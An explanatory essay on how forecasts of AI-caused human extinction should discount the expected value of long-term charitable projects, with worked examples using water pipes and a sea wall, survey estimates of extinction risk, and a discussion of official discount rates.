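# How the Risk of AI-Caused Extinction Changes the Value of Other Long-Term Work

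## What does it mean to discount other work by the chance of AI-caused extinction?

An extinction discount is the reduction in a project's expected value due to the chance that humanity goes extinct before the project's benefits arrive. Economists have long applied a small discount of this kind to costs and benefits far in the future. Some researchers think that AI-caused extinction, meaning the death of all humans as a result of advanced AI, is far more likely than any natural catastrophe and could come within a decade or two. If they are right, the discount may no longer be small. It would most reduce the value of long-horizon work, whose benefits mostly arrive years or decades after someone pays for it.

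Suppose a funder is considering replacing a city's lead water pipes. The work would give residents 1,000 extra years of healthy life, 25 in each of the next forty years. Then the funder hears that AI may kill everyone within ten years. Three-quarters of the benefits would come after those ten years. Should the funder still pay for the pipes?

Extinction would remove everyone who could have received the programme's later benefits. Because there is some chance that it happens before those benefits arrive, the programme's expected benefits are smaller than they would be without that risk.

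This reasoning is hard to dispute, at least for work that helps people. It applies less clearly to work that helps animals, since some animals might outlive us. People disagree about how large the reduction is and what a funder should do about it.

Expected value is the average of a project's possible results, weighted by their probabilities, so a 10% chance of $100 has an expected value of $10. Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction in the next ten years and no risk after that. The expected number of healthy years that the pipes provide after the first decade then falls from 750 to 675. The expected number within the first decade falls from 250 by at most 25, and by less if extinction would come later in the decade. The programme is therefore worth between 900 and 925 healthy years, which is 7.5% to 10% less than the original 1,000.

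The figure of 910 healthy years is an average over possible outcomes. If humanity survives, the pipes deliver the full 1,000, and if it doesn't, they deliver 250 or fewer. The average matters because the funder has to decide before knowing which will happen. A funder who writes the pipes off is in effect treating a 10% chance of extinction as a certainty, while one who ignores the danger because survival is likely is treating that chance as zero. *Small chance of disaster*, an article on climate policy, illustrates the second mistake with the example of a house fire, which is unlikely but would be bad enough that a fire extinguisher may still be worth buying.

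### Risk over time

To discount a forty-year programme, the funder needs the survival probability, the chance that humanity still exists at a given date, for each year in which the pipes would do some good. A claim such as "AI may kill everyone within ten years" gives only a probability and a deadline, which isn't enough. In the example, the survival probability is 90% in year ten and still 90% in year forty.

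The survival probability depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance of extinction in a period given survival up to its start. A hazard rate of 1% for 2040 means that if humanity reaches the start of 2040, it has a 1% chance of dying out during that year.

A hazard rate describes period risk, the chance of extinction within a single period. Cumulative risk is the chance of extinction over many periods, and it can be large even when the risk in each period is tiny. The Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change, put the chance of extinction at 0.1% a year. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay on how much extinction risk should lower the value of the distant future, calculates that this rate gives about a 90% chance of surviving one century and less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years.

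People also convert a total risk over a period into an annual rate. In *How do effectiveness estimates change if everyone saved dies in 10 years?*, an online discussion among donors, one participant proposed treating a 20% chance of doom over twenty years as roughly one extra percentage point on the annual discount rate. The arithmetic is about right, but it spreads the danger evenly over the twenty years, and applying the extra point beyond that assumes that the danger continues.

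Whether a danger continues depends on its kind. A state risk lasts as long as some condition does, while a transition risk, also called a step risk, is one that humanity runs once, while passing through a change. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, traces the distinction to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Asteroids are a state risk: without any means of deflecting them, the chance of a large impact by 2030 is higher than the chance of one by 2029, because there is one more year in which it could happen. The entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk, since the threat comes from the technology's arrival and does not generally grow with the time that takes.

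This makes a large difference to the value of the pipes. Two advisers might agree on a 10% chance of extinction within ten years. The chance of surviving to year forty is 90% if, as one adviser believes, this is a transition risk that ends after the first decade, but about 66% if, as the other expects, the same risk recurs in every later decade. A funder who hears only the ten-year figure can't tell which view an adviser holds, yet the second view discounts the programme's last benefits by about 34%, more than three times as much as the first.

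### Extinction and other catastrophes

Much of the writing on AI risk gives probabilities for existential catastrophe, which includes extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. One example is lasting disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer have any real say over their future.

For someone who cares mainly about the next million years, human extinction and disempowerment by AI may be nearly as bad as each other, so counting them together is convenient. They should be counted separately when valuing work on water pipes, because children would still drink the water in a world where humanity was disempowered.

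In *Robust Longterm Comparisons* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord uses a simple model that multiplies the number of people alive at each moment by how well each of them is living, then adds up the moments. He represents extinction as the number of people falling to zero, and other existential catastrophes as wellbeing falling to zero, the level at which a person would be indifferent to living a while longer. Either way, the product is zero and the future has lost its value. But if clean water improves each person's health by a given amount, that gain is worth as much as ever when billions of people are living at zero wellbeing, and worth nothing after extinction because nobody is alive to benefit.

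Discounting ordinary work by the probability of existential catastrophe will usually take off too much. In *Curious if GWWC takes into account existential risk*, for example, a researcher at Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, converted Ord's earlier estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe over a hundred years into a discount of about 0.2% a year. The conversion is correct, but some of the catastrophes in that 1 in 6 would leave a charity's beneficiaries alive and still in need of help.

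The probability that transformative AI will arrive is an even worse guide. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, a 2022 post, argued that the charity evaluator GiveWell should raise its discount rate because such AI would upend the world. It converted one researcher's estimate, a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040, into 3.8% a year. A commenter objected that for programmes that save lives, only the chance of extinction or global catastrophe should count. AI that arrives and kills nobody might take years to reach the poorest countries, and if it raised living standards or life expectancy there, a life saved today would be worth more. The author accepted that this weakened the conclusion.

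### Undercutting and outweighing

The claim that nothing else matters if AI kills everyone could mean either that AI lowers the value of other projects (*undercuts* them) or that AI work is worth more than they are (*outweighs* them). The extinction discount is a form of undercutting.

In the example, the risk of extinction reduces the value of the pipes only slightly, from 1,000 healthy years to at least 900. If spending the same money on making AI safer would save 5,000 healthy years in expectation, the funder should prefer the AI work. This would be true even without the discount, because 5,000 is also more than the pipes' full value of 1,000.

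Conversely, the pipes can be the better use of the grant even if the danger halves their value, provided the AI safety groups have so little use for more money that giving it to them would save only 200 healthy years.

The two claims call for different evidence. To estimate how much the risk from AI reduces the value of the pipes, a funder needs the probability of extinction and its likely date. To judge whether AI work is worth more than the pipes, the funder also needs to know how much a grant would lower that probability. A high probability is weak evidence of how much a grant would lower it, and if money cannot reduce the danger, the size of the danger is no reason to spend money on it.

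The discount can change the choice between two projects unrelated to AI when their benefits are close. Suppose new water pipes would provide 960 healthy years, spread evenly over a decade, and a vaccination drive would provide 950, all within the next two years. Without the risk of extinction, the pipes are the better choice. With a 10% risk spread evenly over the decade, the pipes' expected benefit falls to about 912 healthy years. The drive loses at most 2%, which leaves it with at least 931, so it becomes the better choice.

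AI could also make a project less valuable without causing extinction, by solving the problem itself or by changing the world so much that the plan no longer makes sense. It can raise a project's value too. For example, controls on the ingredients of biological weapons matter more once AI can supply the missing know-how. An extinction discount leaves out these effects, so they need separate estimates.

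### Extinction and impatience

A discount for extinction looks the same in a calculation as pure time preference, which is far more controversial. Pure time preference means counting a benefit for less merely because it comes later. Ord defines it as whatever discount remains after allowing for the fact that later people may be richer, that later benefits are less certain, and that society may no longer exist. Even at a rate as low as 1% a year, he points out, a stream of damage that begins in 500 years and lasts a billion years counts as less bad than a single year of the same damage today.

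Most philosophers think the rate should be zero, though this is disputed, as Greaves's survey *Discounting for climate change* shows. The main argument for zero is that morality should be impartial between times, so curing a headache does the same good in any year. Some economists reply that morality permits some partiality towards one's own time, or that a zero rate would demand absurd sacrifices. Kenneth Arrow calculated that, under some plausible-looking assumptions, a zero rate would require people to save more than two-thirds of their income for future generations.

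The extinction discount applies whichever side of this argument is right. Someone who thinks that a child's health in 2060 matters exactly as much as a child's health today must still account for the chance that there will be no children in 2060. In *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (2016) held that uncertainty about whether future welfare will exist is the only good reason to discount it. He put the proper rate at 0.01% a year or less, which shows how small an extinction discount can be when the risk is low.

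On paper, British official practice separates impatience from the risk of catastrophe. HM Treasury's guidance on comparing present and future benefits, *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026), sets a standard discount rate of 3.5% a year. Of this, 2 percentage points reflect the expectation that people will grow richer, 0.5 points are for pure time preference, and 1 point is for "catastrophic risk". For projects that run beyond fifty years, officials must repeat the calculation without pure time preference, in keeping with the Stern Review's view that impatience cannot justify large and irreversible transfers of wealth from the future to the present. The repeated calculation still includes the 1 point for catastrophic risk.

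GiveWell (2020) made the same distinction in an internal note, which set a discount rate of 0% for pure time preference and 1.4% a year for events that might stop the expected benefits from arriving. Rethink Priorities' *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* recommended keeping both rates, the second tentatively.

Both risk figures include more than extinction, so neither is a forecast of it. GiveWell's 1.4% covers political instability and changes in economic structure along with catastrophe. The Treasury's 1% mixes existential risk with individual mortality and the risk of obsolescence, in unspecified amounts, according to *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report that the Treasury commissioned. Discount rates in economic models can also combine different things. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a single rate may reflect both short-sightedness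 and the fear of human extinction. A funder who becomes more worried about AI has no way to update such a rate, because only the part that reflects extinction risk should change, and the size of that part is unknown.

A more practical reason to keep extinction separate from impatience is that people can reduce the risk of extinction. Ng compares it to the risk of a house fire. The more likely your house is to burn down, the less sense it makes to redecorate, and the more sense it seems to make to clear a firebreak. In this comparison, the pipes are the redecoration and AI safety work is the firebreak. Yet Ng found, to his surprise, that a higher probability of extinction can either raise or lower the amount worth spending to reduce that probability.

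In the single-event form of the argument, there is only one danger, and a higher chance of extinction lowers the value of unrelated work but not the value of survival. The repeated-risk form assumes that similar dangers return every century. A higher level of risk then also shrinks the future we would secure by surviving this century, which lowers the value of preventing AI-caused extinction.

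## How likely do forecasters think AI-caused extinction is, and by when?

The water-pipe example assumed a 10% chance of extinction within ten years. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes and criticises his remark. Two surveys from earlier that year asked groups of people about similar dangers, but neither asked about AI-caused extinction alone.

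The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly collects predictions from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments). In its ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, organisers asked panellists how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. Panellists considered a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. To combine these into one estimate, a funder has to decide how likely rapid progress is. The result would still not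 be a probability of extinction, because such a catastrophe could leave nearly nine-tenths of humanity alive.

Estimates were much higher in the other survey. In February 2026, people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in AI safety and related fields, answered the question "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The question wasn't limited to AI, so the answers also include any risk from nuclear war or engineered pandemics.

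### Older estimates

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 provides forecasts of extinction by itself, with dates. From June to October, 169 superforecasters and experts forecast threats to humanity, wrote out their reasons and tried to change each other's minds. They estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or to reduce the world's population below 5,000, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The median AI expert gave this a 3% chance by 2100 and the median superforecaster 0.38%, as Hadshar reports in an analysis written with the tournament's organisers.

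A year later, AI Impacts ran a much larger survey, of 2,778 AI researchers (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). Of these, 1,321 gave a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The question set no time limit. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and, in its *FAQ* on methods, promised the results "soon".

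| Who answered | What they were estimating | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | No date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experts, 2026, slow progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | |
| Panel experts, 2026, rapid progress | The same | 1% | 5% | 10% | |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | | | 25% | |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | AI-caused extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | |
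| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | | | | 5% |

All the figures in the table are medians. Forecasters attribute only part of the risk to AI. Superforecasters in the tournament put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, including 0.074% for nuclear weapons and about 0.004% for natural causes. In the 2026 panel's rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI, compared with about 30% in the slow scenario.

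### Why a headline figure is rarely the right discount

Most of the numbers in this table cover outcomes in which many people survive, so a funder can't simply subtract one from a project's value. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100, four times their figure for extinction. If the same ratio held in 2026, the panel's 10% for a world of rapid progress would correspond to about 2.5% for extinction. This is a rough guess, since it applies one group's ratio from 2022 to a different group four years later.

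The Summit's 25% estimate would probably also be lower if it excluded disempowerment, though the survey doesn't show by how much. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another thought full extinction would be "fairly hard" to bring about.

News reports add to the confusion because the risks they describe are not always extinction. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people use "p(doom)", the popular shorthand for these estimates, to mean only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. In September 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction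 warning*. Experts in a study publicised by the University of Queensland (2026) thought that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody acted. The study counted losses of over $100 billion as a catastrophe.

Some estimates also depend on a condition that may never be met. Grace and her colleagues asked researchers to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, would exist at some point. The median researcher then gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction. The figure for a particular project should be lower if such machines might not arrive while it is running. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a more extreme estimate from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put the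 risk of extinction within three years at 70%, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

The time horizon matters at least as much. The tournament's AI experts thought extinction by 2100 was 150 times as likely as extinction by 2030. If a funder applied their 3% estimate for 2100 to a vaccination drive ending in 2030, most of that risk would fall after the drive was over. Funders can't apply an undated estimate, such as the 50% that the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving gave in an interview, to a project of a particular length without further assumptions. Writers can also change a horizon by accident. Shendruk's article quotes Hubinger's 10% "within the next decade" and a few lines later gives it as a chance of destruction by 2030.

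### Who answers the surveys

People who already worry about extinction are more likely to attend a summit about it, so the Summit's figures are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the median audience member chose the 40–60% band for extinction or severe disempowerment. The question was adapted from one to which AI researchers had given a median answer of 5%. Self-selection probably explains much of the gap, though the wording differed slightly and AI had advanced considerably in the two years between the surveys.

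The researcher survey also has a selection problem. It went to about 20,000 people, and fewer than one in seven answered. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If other sceptics declined too, the published median is too high, but nobody knows how many did.

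Selection doesn't show that the worried groups are wrong, because someone who examined the arguments and found them convincing might well go to work on the problem. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed a set of forecasts of AI progress in 2025. Three-quarters of the forecasters saw more than a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes from high-level machine intelligence. The group's median forecasts on benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. That is some reason to take their views on the technology seriously, though a person can predict benchmark scores well and still be wrong about extinction.

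### Should a funder average the estimates?

People within the same group disagree enormously. In the 2023 researcher survey, the middle 90% of answers to the main question ran from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Answers at the Summit ranged from 5% to 95%. Among the tournament's superforecasters, the highest estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate.

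The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI and had them examine each other's views. The concerned participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

The best argument for averaging forecasts is that it usually makes them more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's predictions with what happened on the first 38 questions to resolve. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation. The comparison also gave little reason to favor one side's forecasts over the other's. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy on the short-term questions was unrelated to how high they thought the long-term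 risk was.

Averaging forecasts cancels out errors in opposite directions, but not errors that everyone shares. Both of the tournament's main groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. If the groups also shared an error about extinction risk, in either direction, averaging their forecasts would not remove it.

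People also copy each other. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with far less spread than among humans. The models probably agree because they learned the answer from published polls, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Including their answers in an average would mostly count those polls again. Averaging the forecasts of people who read the same blogs may also count the same opinions more than once, though this is harder to see.

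The choice of average matters too. In the 2023 survey, the median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%. Suppose nine forecasters say 0.1% and a tenth says 50%. The median is 0.1%, but the mean is about 5%. If the funder thinks each of the ten is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct probability, since there is a one in ten chance that the risk is 50%. If the funder thinks the tenth forecaster misread the question, the median is better.

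There is some evidence that respondents answer carelessly. A second version of the researchers' question asked only about catastrophes due to humans losing control of advanced AI. These are a subset of the catastrophes in the main question, so they can't be more likely. Yet the median answer was 10%, twice the median for the main question. Different people answered the two versions, which may explain part of the gap, but a twofold difference in the wrong direction is still large.

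Critics such as Shendruk conclude that the numbers shouldn't be trusted because there are no data behind them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who puts the risk at 10–20%, told CNN that anyone giving such figures is "really just making a wild guess". That is a good reason not to care whether the answer is 4% or 5%, but funders still have to choose what to fund, and ignoring the risk is a guess too. It seems more sensible to work out what to fund at both 0.12% and 20%, and to worry about the right average only if the two answers differ.

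### From a headline figure to a usable one

Suppose a project will deliver its last benefits in 2039. The funder can roughly estimate the chance that AI causes extinction before then by taking the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives by 2039 and multiplying it by the chance of extinction if it arrives.

The first can come from the expert panel's eighth wave, held in April and May 2026, which covered artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means an AI system that can outperform a highly skilled professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert gives a 25% chance that this happens by 2039, 50% by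 2050 and 75% by 2065. The chance of AGI by 2039 is therefore 80% of 25%, or 20%.

For the second number, the 2022 tournament is useful again. In a follow-up survey, 23 AI experts estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. Their median was 6%. Multiplying gives

0.20 × 0.06 = 0.012,

or a 1.2% chance of extinction by 2039. With the superforecasters' median for the second number, 1%, the result is 0.2%. For the water pipes, which would keep working until about 2065, the chance of arrival is 60% and the two results are 3.6% and 0.6%.

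These figures could be too high, because the 6% includes extinction from causes other than AI, and extinction decades after AGI, when the project is already over. The tournament's definition of AGI was also stricter than the panel's, since it required AGI to substitute fully for human labour.

But these estimates could also be too low. People would have less time to prepare for AGI if it arrived by 2039 than if it arrived in 2070, and the 2026 panel thought a catastrophe by 2050 was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. The panel may also expect AGI too late. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. By 8 May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours.

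A funder can replace either number. The median attendee at the Summit gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. Someone who agreed and thought AGI had a 10% chance of killing everyone soon after it arrived would put the risk of extinction by 2033 at 5%. Hubinger puts the risk within a decade at 10%. The panel gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, so the two estimates are consistent only if AGI is at least 50% likely to kill everyone almost immediately. Anyone who shares Hubinger's estimate must expect AGI much sooner than the panel does, or think it far more lethal than the tournament's experts did.

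## How much value does a given probability remove?

To turn a forecast into an extinction discount, a funder multiplies the benefit a project would deliver in each year by the probability that humanity survives to that year, and then adds up the results. If b₁ is the benefit in year one, S₁ is the survival probability for year one, and so on, the project's expected value is

V = b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃ + …

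up to the last year in which it does any good. The survival probabilities come from the hazard rates. To reach the end of year three, humanity has to get through years one, two and three, so

S₃ = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × (1 − h₃),

where h₁ is the hazard rate in year one. With hazard rates of 1%, 1% and 5%, S₃ is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.93, and a benefit of 100 in year three is worth 93.

The probability of surviving to a given date can't rise as the date gets later, so a later benefit loses at least as much value as an equal benefit that comes earlier.

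A larger version of the water-pipe programme, in four cities instead of one, would provide 100 extra healthy years in each of the next forty years, or 4,000 in all. The rough estimates at the end of the previous section put the risk of AI-caused extinction at 1.2% by 2039 and 3.6% by 2065. If the risk grows steadily between those dates, the expected total falls to about 3,925 healthy years, a loss of about 2%.

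### One danger at one date

The formula becomes much simpler if the whole danger falls at a single date. Call the date T and the probability of extinction p. Humanity is certain to survive until T, and afterwards its survival probability is 1 − p, so

V = benefits before T + (1 − p) × benefits after T.

With a 25% chance of extinction at the end of year ten, the pipes provide an expected 1,000 + 0.75 × 3,000 = 3,250 healthy years, or 81% of the original 4,000. This example is pessimistic because the Summit attendees' median of 25% covered the whole period to 2100 and included disempowerment as well as extinction.

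The share of value lost is p multiplied by the share of the benefits that come after T. Here, with a 25% risk and 75% of the benefits coming after T, the loss is about 19%. A funder who reduces the value of the pipes by the full 25% reduces it too much, because a quarter of the benefits arrive before T.

Even when all of a project's benefits come after the danger, only a very high probability of extinction makes the project nearly worthless. Reducing its value tenfold takes a 90% chance of extinction, and reducing it a hundredfold takes 99%. Two people who put the risk at 1% and 10% disagree tenfold about the danger, but they value the project at 99% and 90% of its full worth. If they put the risk at 90% and 99%, their estimates are still nine points apart, but one values the project ten times as highly as the other.

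A tenfold cut in value may be impossible for a project that produces benefits from the start. If there is a 90% chance of extinction at the end of year five, the pipes still provide 500 healthy years before then and an expected 0.1 × 3,500 = 350 afterwards. The total of 850 is 21% of the original. If extinction at the end of year five were certain, the pipes would still provide 500 healthy years, an eighth of the original.

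The same arithmetic applies to a funder's choice between two projects. Suppose one would do k times as much good as the other, but only after T, while the smaller project would do all its good before T. The larger project is still the better choice unless p is greater than 1 − 1/k. If it would do 10% more good, a risk of about 9% is enough to reverse the order. If it would do twice as much good, the risk has to exceed 50%, and if it would do ten times as much, 90%. At the probabilities most forecasters give, the extinction discount can therefore decide between projects of similar value but will rarely outweigh a large advantage.

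### The same risk at a different time

Now suppose that the 25% risk is spread evenly from now to 2100, at a hazard rate of about 0.39% a year. The pipes still provide about 3,700 of their 4,000 healthy years, because much of the danger comes after they have stopped working. They lose only 7% of their value, compared with 19% when the whole risk falls in year ten.

Extinction risk removes more of a project's value when its benefits start late. A sea wall might do nothing for thirty years, until the sea has risen far enough to threaten the city behind it, and then save 100 healthy years annually from year 31 to year 70. Like the pipes, it would provide 4,000 healthy years if there were no risk of extinction.

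| Chance of extinction | Pipes, years 1 to 40 | Sea wall, years 31 to 70 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 25%, spread evenly to 2100 | 3,700 (93%) | 3,300 (82%) |
| 25% at the end of year 10 | 3,250 (81%) | 3,000 (75%) |
| 90% at the end of year 5 | 850 (21%) | 400 (10%) |

A 25% danger removes 25% of the sea wall's value whether it comes in year five or year twenty-five, because all the wall's benefits come after both dates. Its funder can therefore ignore arguments about exactly when in the next thirty years advanced AI will arrive. Timing does matter to the pipes' funder, because a 25% danger in year twenty-five would reduce the pipes' value by only 9%.

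Nobody knows the date, but using the average of the possible dates sometimes works. Each year of delay in a 25% danger adds 25 healthy years to the pipes' expected benefit, so a danger equally likely to come in year five or year fifteen removes as much value as one in year ten.

But the shortcut fails if the danger might come after the project is over. Suppose it is equally likely to come in year ten or year seventy. The expected loss is 375 healthy years, because there is a 50% chance that the danger comes in year ten and removes 750. A funder who used the average date, year forty, would calculate no loss, because the pipes would no longer be providing any benefit by then. Calculating the project's value for each possible date and then averaging the values avoids this error.

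### How economists came to discount for extinction

Economists used this method for the death of a single person before they applied it to humanity. Menahem Yaari's *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965) studies how people should plan their spending when they don't know how long they will live. It weights the satisfaction from spending at a given age by the chance of being alive at that age. *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, a later paper that works through a similar case period by period, discounts the future only for the chance that the person will not be alive.

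That paper also applies the (1 − p) rule to a loan. The interest rate is zero and insurance is fairly priced. A consumer receives $1 now and repays 1/(1 − p) dollars in the next period, but only if still alive. If the chance of dying is 25%, the repayment is $1.33. A lender who makes thousands of these loans breaks even, because the borrowers who survive pay enough extra to cover those who die.

Nobody can spread the risk of human extinction in this way. Extinction would affect every borrower and lender at once, and a charity with a hundred long-horizon projects would lose the later benefits of all of them. Expected value is still a reasonable guide for choosing a project, but holding many projects does not make the average result more likely.

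When economists apply the method to a whole society, they substitute the end of humanity for a person's death. The Stern Review treated the possibility of extinction as the only good reason to value the welfare of future generations less than our own, and based its rate of 0.1% a year on that possibility. Over forty years, this rate takes only about 2% off the value of the pipes, leaving roughly 3,920 healthy years.

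A constant annual risk matters much more over longer periods. If the chance of surviving a century is 90%, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is less than one in 22,000. *Extinction risk and longtermism* calls the first figure plausible and the second far too pessimistic. It also reports Ng's objection that Stern exaggerated the annual risk by at least a factor of ten.

At Ng's rate of 0.01% a year, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 37%. If the annual risk never changed, humanity could expect to last about 1,000 more years at Stern's rate and 10,000 at Ng's. Someone deciding how much to sacrifice for the distant future therefore has to choose between the two rates. That choice isn't necessary when deciding whether to replace water pipes, because Ng's rate would reduce the programme's benefit of 4,000 healthy years by only about 8, and Stern's by about 80.

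Recent forecasts vary too much to settle whether Stern's or Ng's rate was closer. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, or about 0.013% a year, which is close to Ng's rate. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade averages at least 1% a year over that decade, ten times Stern's rate and a hundred times Ng's. Both economists wrote before most people took AI seriously as a cause of extinction, and someone who shares Hubinger's view would have to reject both rates for the coming decade.

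### The British Treasury's catastrophe rate

HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) uses a much higher figure. Its discount rate includes 1 percentage point for catastrophic risk, labelled L. For benefits to health and life, the guidance leaves out the part of the rate that reflects growing wealth, because an extra year of life is worth no less to someone who is richer. The health rate is therefore 1.5%, and L makes up two-thirds of it.

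If L were simply a constant annual chance of human extinction, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving the next hundred years. The pipes would lose 18% of their value, about as much as they lose from a 25% risk of extinction in year ten.

But L also covers lesser dangers, such as natural disasters unconnected with the project. The guidance warns that the standard rate may not suit overseas aid, partly because the probability of catastrophic risk can differ significantly between countries. Those differences must come from the lesser dangers, since human extinction would affect every country.

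Combining extinction and lesser disasters in one number is also a problem because they can have opposite effects on how much a society should save. According to a UK government policy paper, a society should use more of its resources soon, instead of saving them, when L is higher. This makes sense if the danger is extinction, since there may be nobody left to use what we save, but much less sense if the danger is a severe depression, which would leave people poorer and so more in need of what we had saved.

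In their review of the discount rate, Freeman and Groom recommended taking half a percentage point off the rate for this reason. They wanted to keep L at 1% but redefine it as a premium for systematic risk, the tendency of most public projects to bring the largest benefits when the economy is doing well and people need them least. Officials would allow for obsolescence when estimating a project's benefits, and the rate would no longer reflect individual mortality. On this reading, the 1% is not an estimate of the chance that humanity dies out.

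The Treasury revised the approach to discounting in *The Green Book*, its main manual for appraising public spending, on 28 October 2026. The headline discount rate fell from 3.5% to 3%, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. Freeman and Groom had proposed the same rate, made up of 2% for a risk-free benefit and 1% for systematic risk. Ministers accepted 15 of their 23 recommendations in full and another five in part, so the Treasury may have adopted the 3% rate without adopting their interpretation of the 1%.

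A funder who is worried about AI shouldn't assume that an official discount rate already allows for the danger. It is better to estimate separately the probability that humanity survives to each year, then multiply that year's discounted benefit by it. If the official rate includes an allowance for extinction, the funder should remove it first to avoid counting the same danger twice.

Discounting for other reasons slightly reduces the share of value that extinction risk removes, because later benefits already count for less. At the February guidance's health rates, benefits after year ten make up 69% of the pipes' present value, compared with 75% without discounting. A 25% chance of extinction in year ten therefore removes 17% of the value instead of 19%.

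### A danger that humanity runs once

Stern's rate is the same every year. A constant rate describes asteroid risk reasonably well, since next year is about as dangerous as this one, but it describes a transition risk poorly.

Suppose that the 25% risk in year ten comes from the arrival of advanced AI, and that humanity will be safe if it survives. A constant annual risk of about 2.8% also adds up to 25% over ten years. But if a funder keeps applying that rate after year ten, they add another 25% risk in each later decade, and the chance of reaching year forty falls to 32% when it should be 75%. The pipes then appear to be worth about 2,350 healthy years instead of 3,250, and the sea wall about 1,000 instead of 3,000.

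A constant rate can also make the danger look too small. Someone who knows only that the risk is 25% by 2100 might convert it into 0.39% a year and conclude that the pipes lose 7% of their value. If the whole danger comes in year ten, the pipes lose 19%. A rate chosen to match the risk by a certain date gives the right survival probability on that date but may be badly wrong on others. When the danger comes early, the rate is too optimistic between the danger and the chosen date, and too pessimistic afterwards.

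The general formula avoids both mistakes because it allows a different hazard rate in each year. For advanced AI, the hazard rate in a given year is roughly the chance that it arrives that year, if it hasn't already, multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone when it does. The rate may rise as the technology gets closer, but it drops to zero once AI has arrived and humanity has survived. If AI has a 6% chance of killing everyone on arrival, the cumulative risk cannot exceed 6%, however long AI takes to arrive. With a constant hazard rate, the cumulative risk would approach 100% over time.

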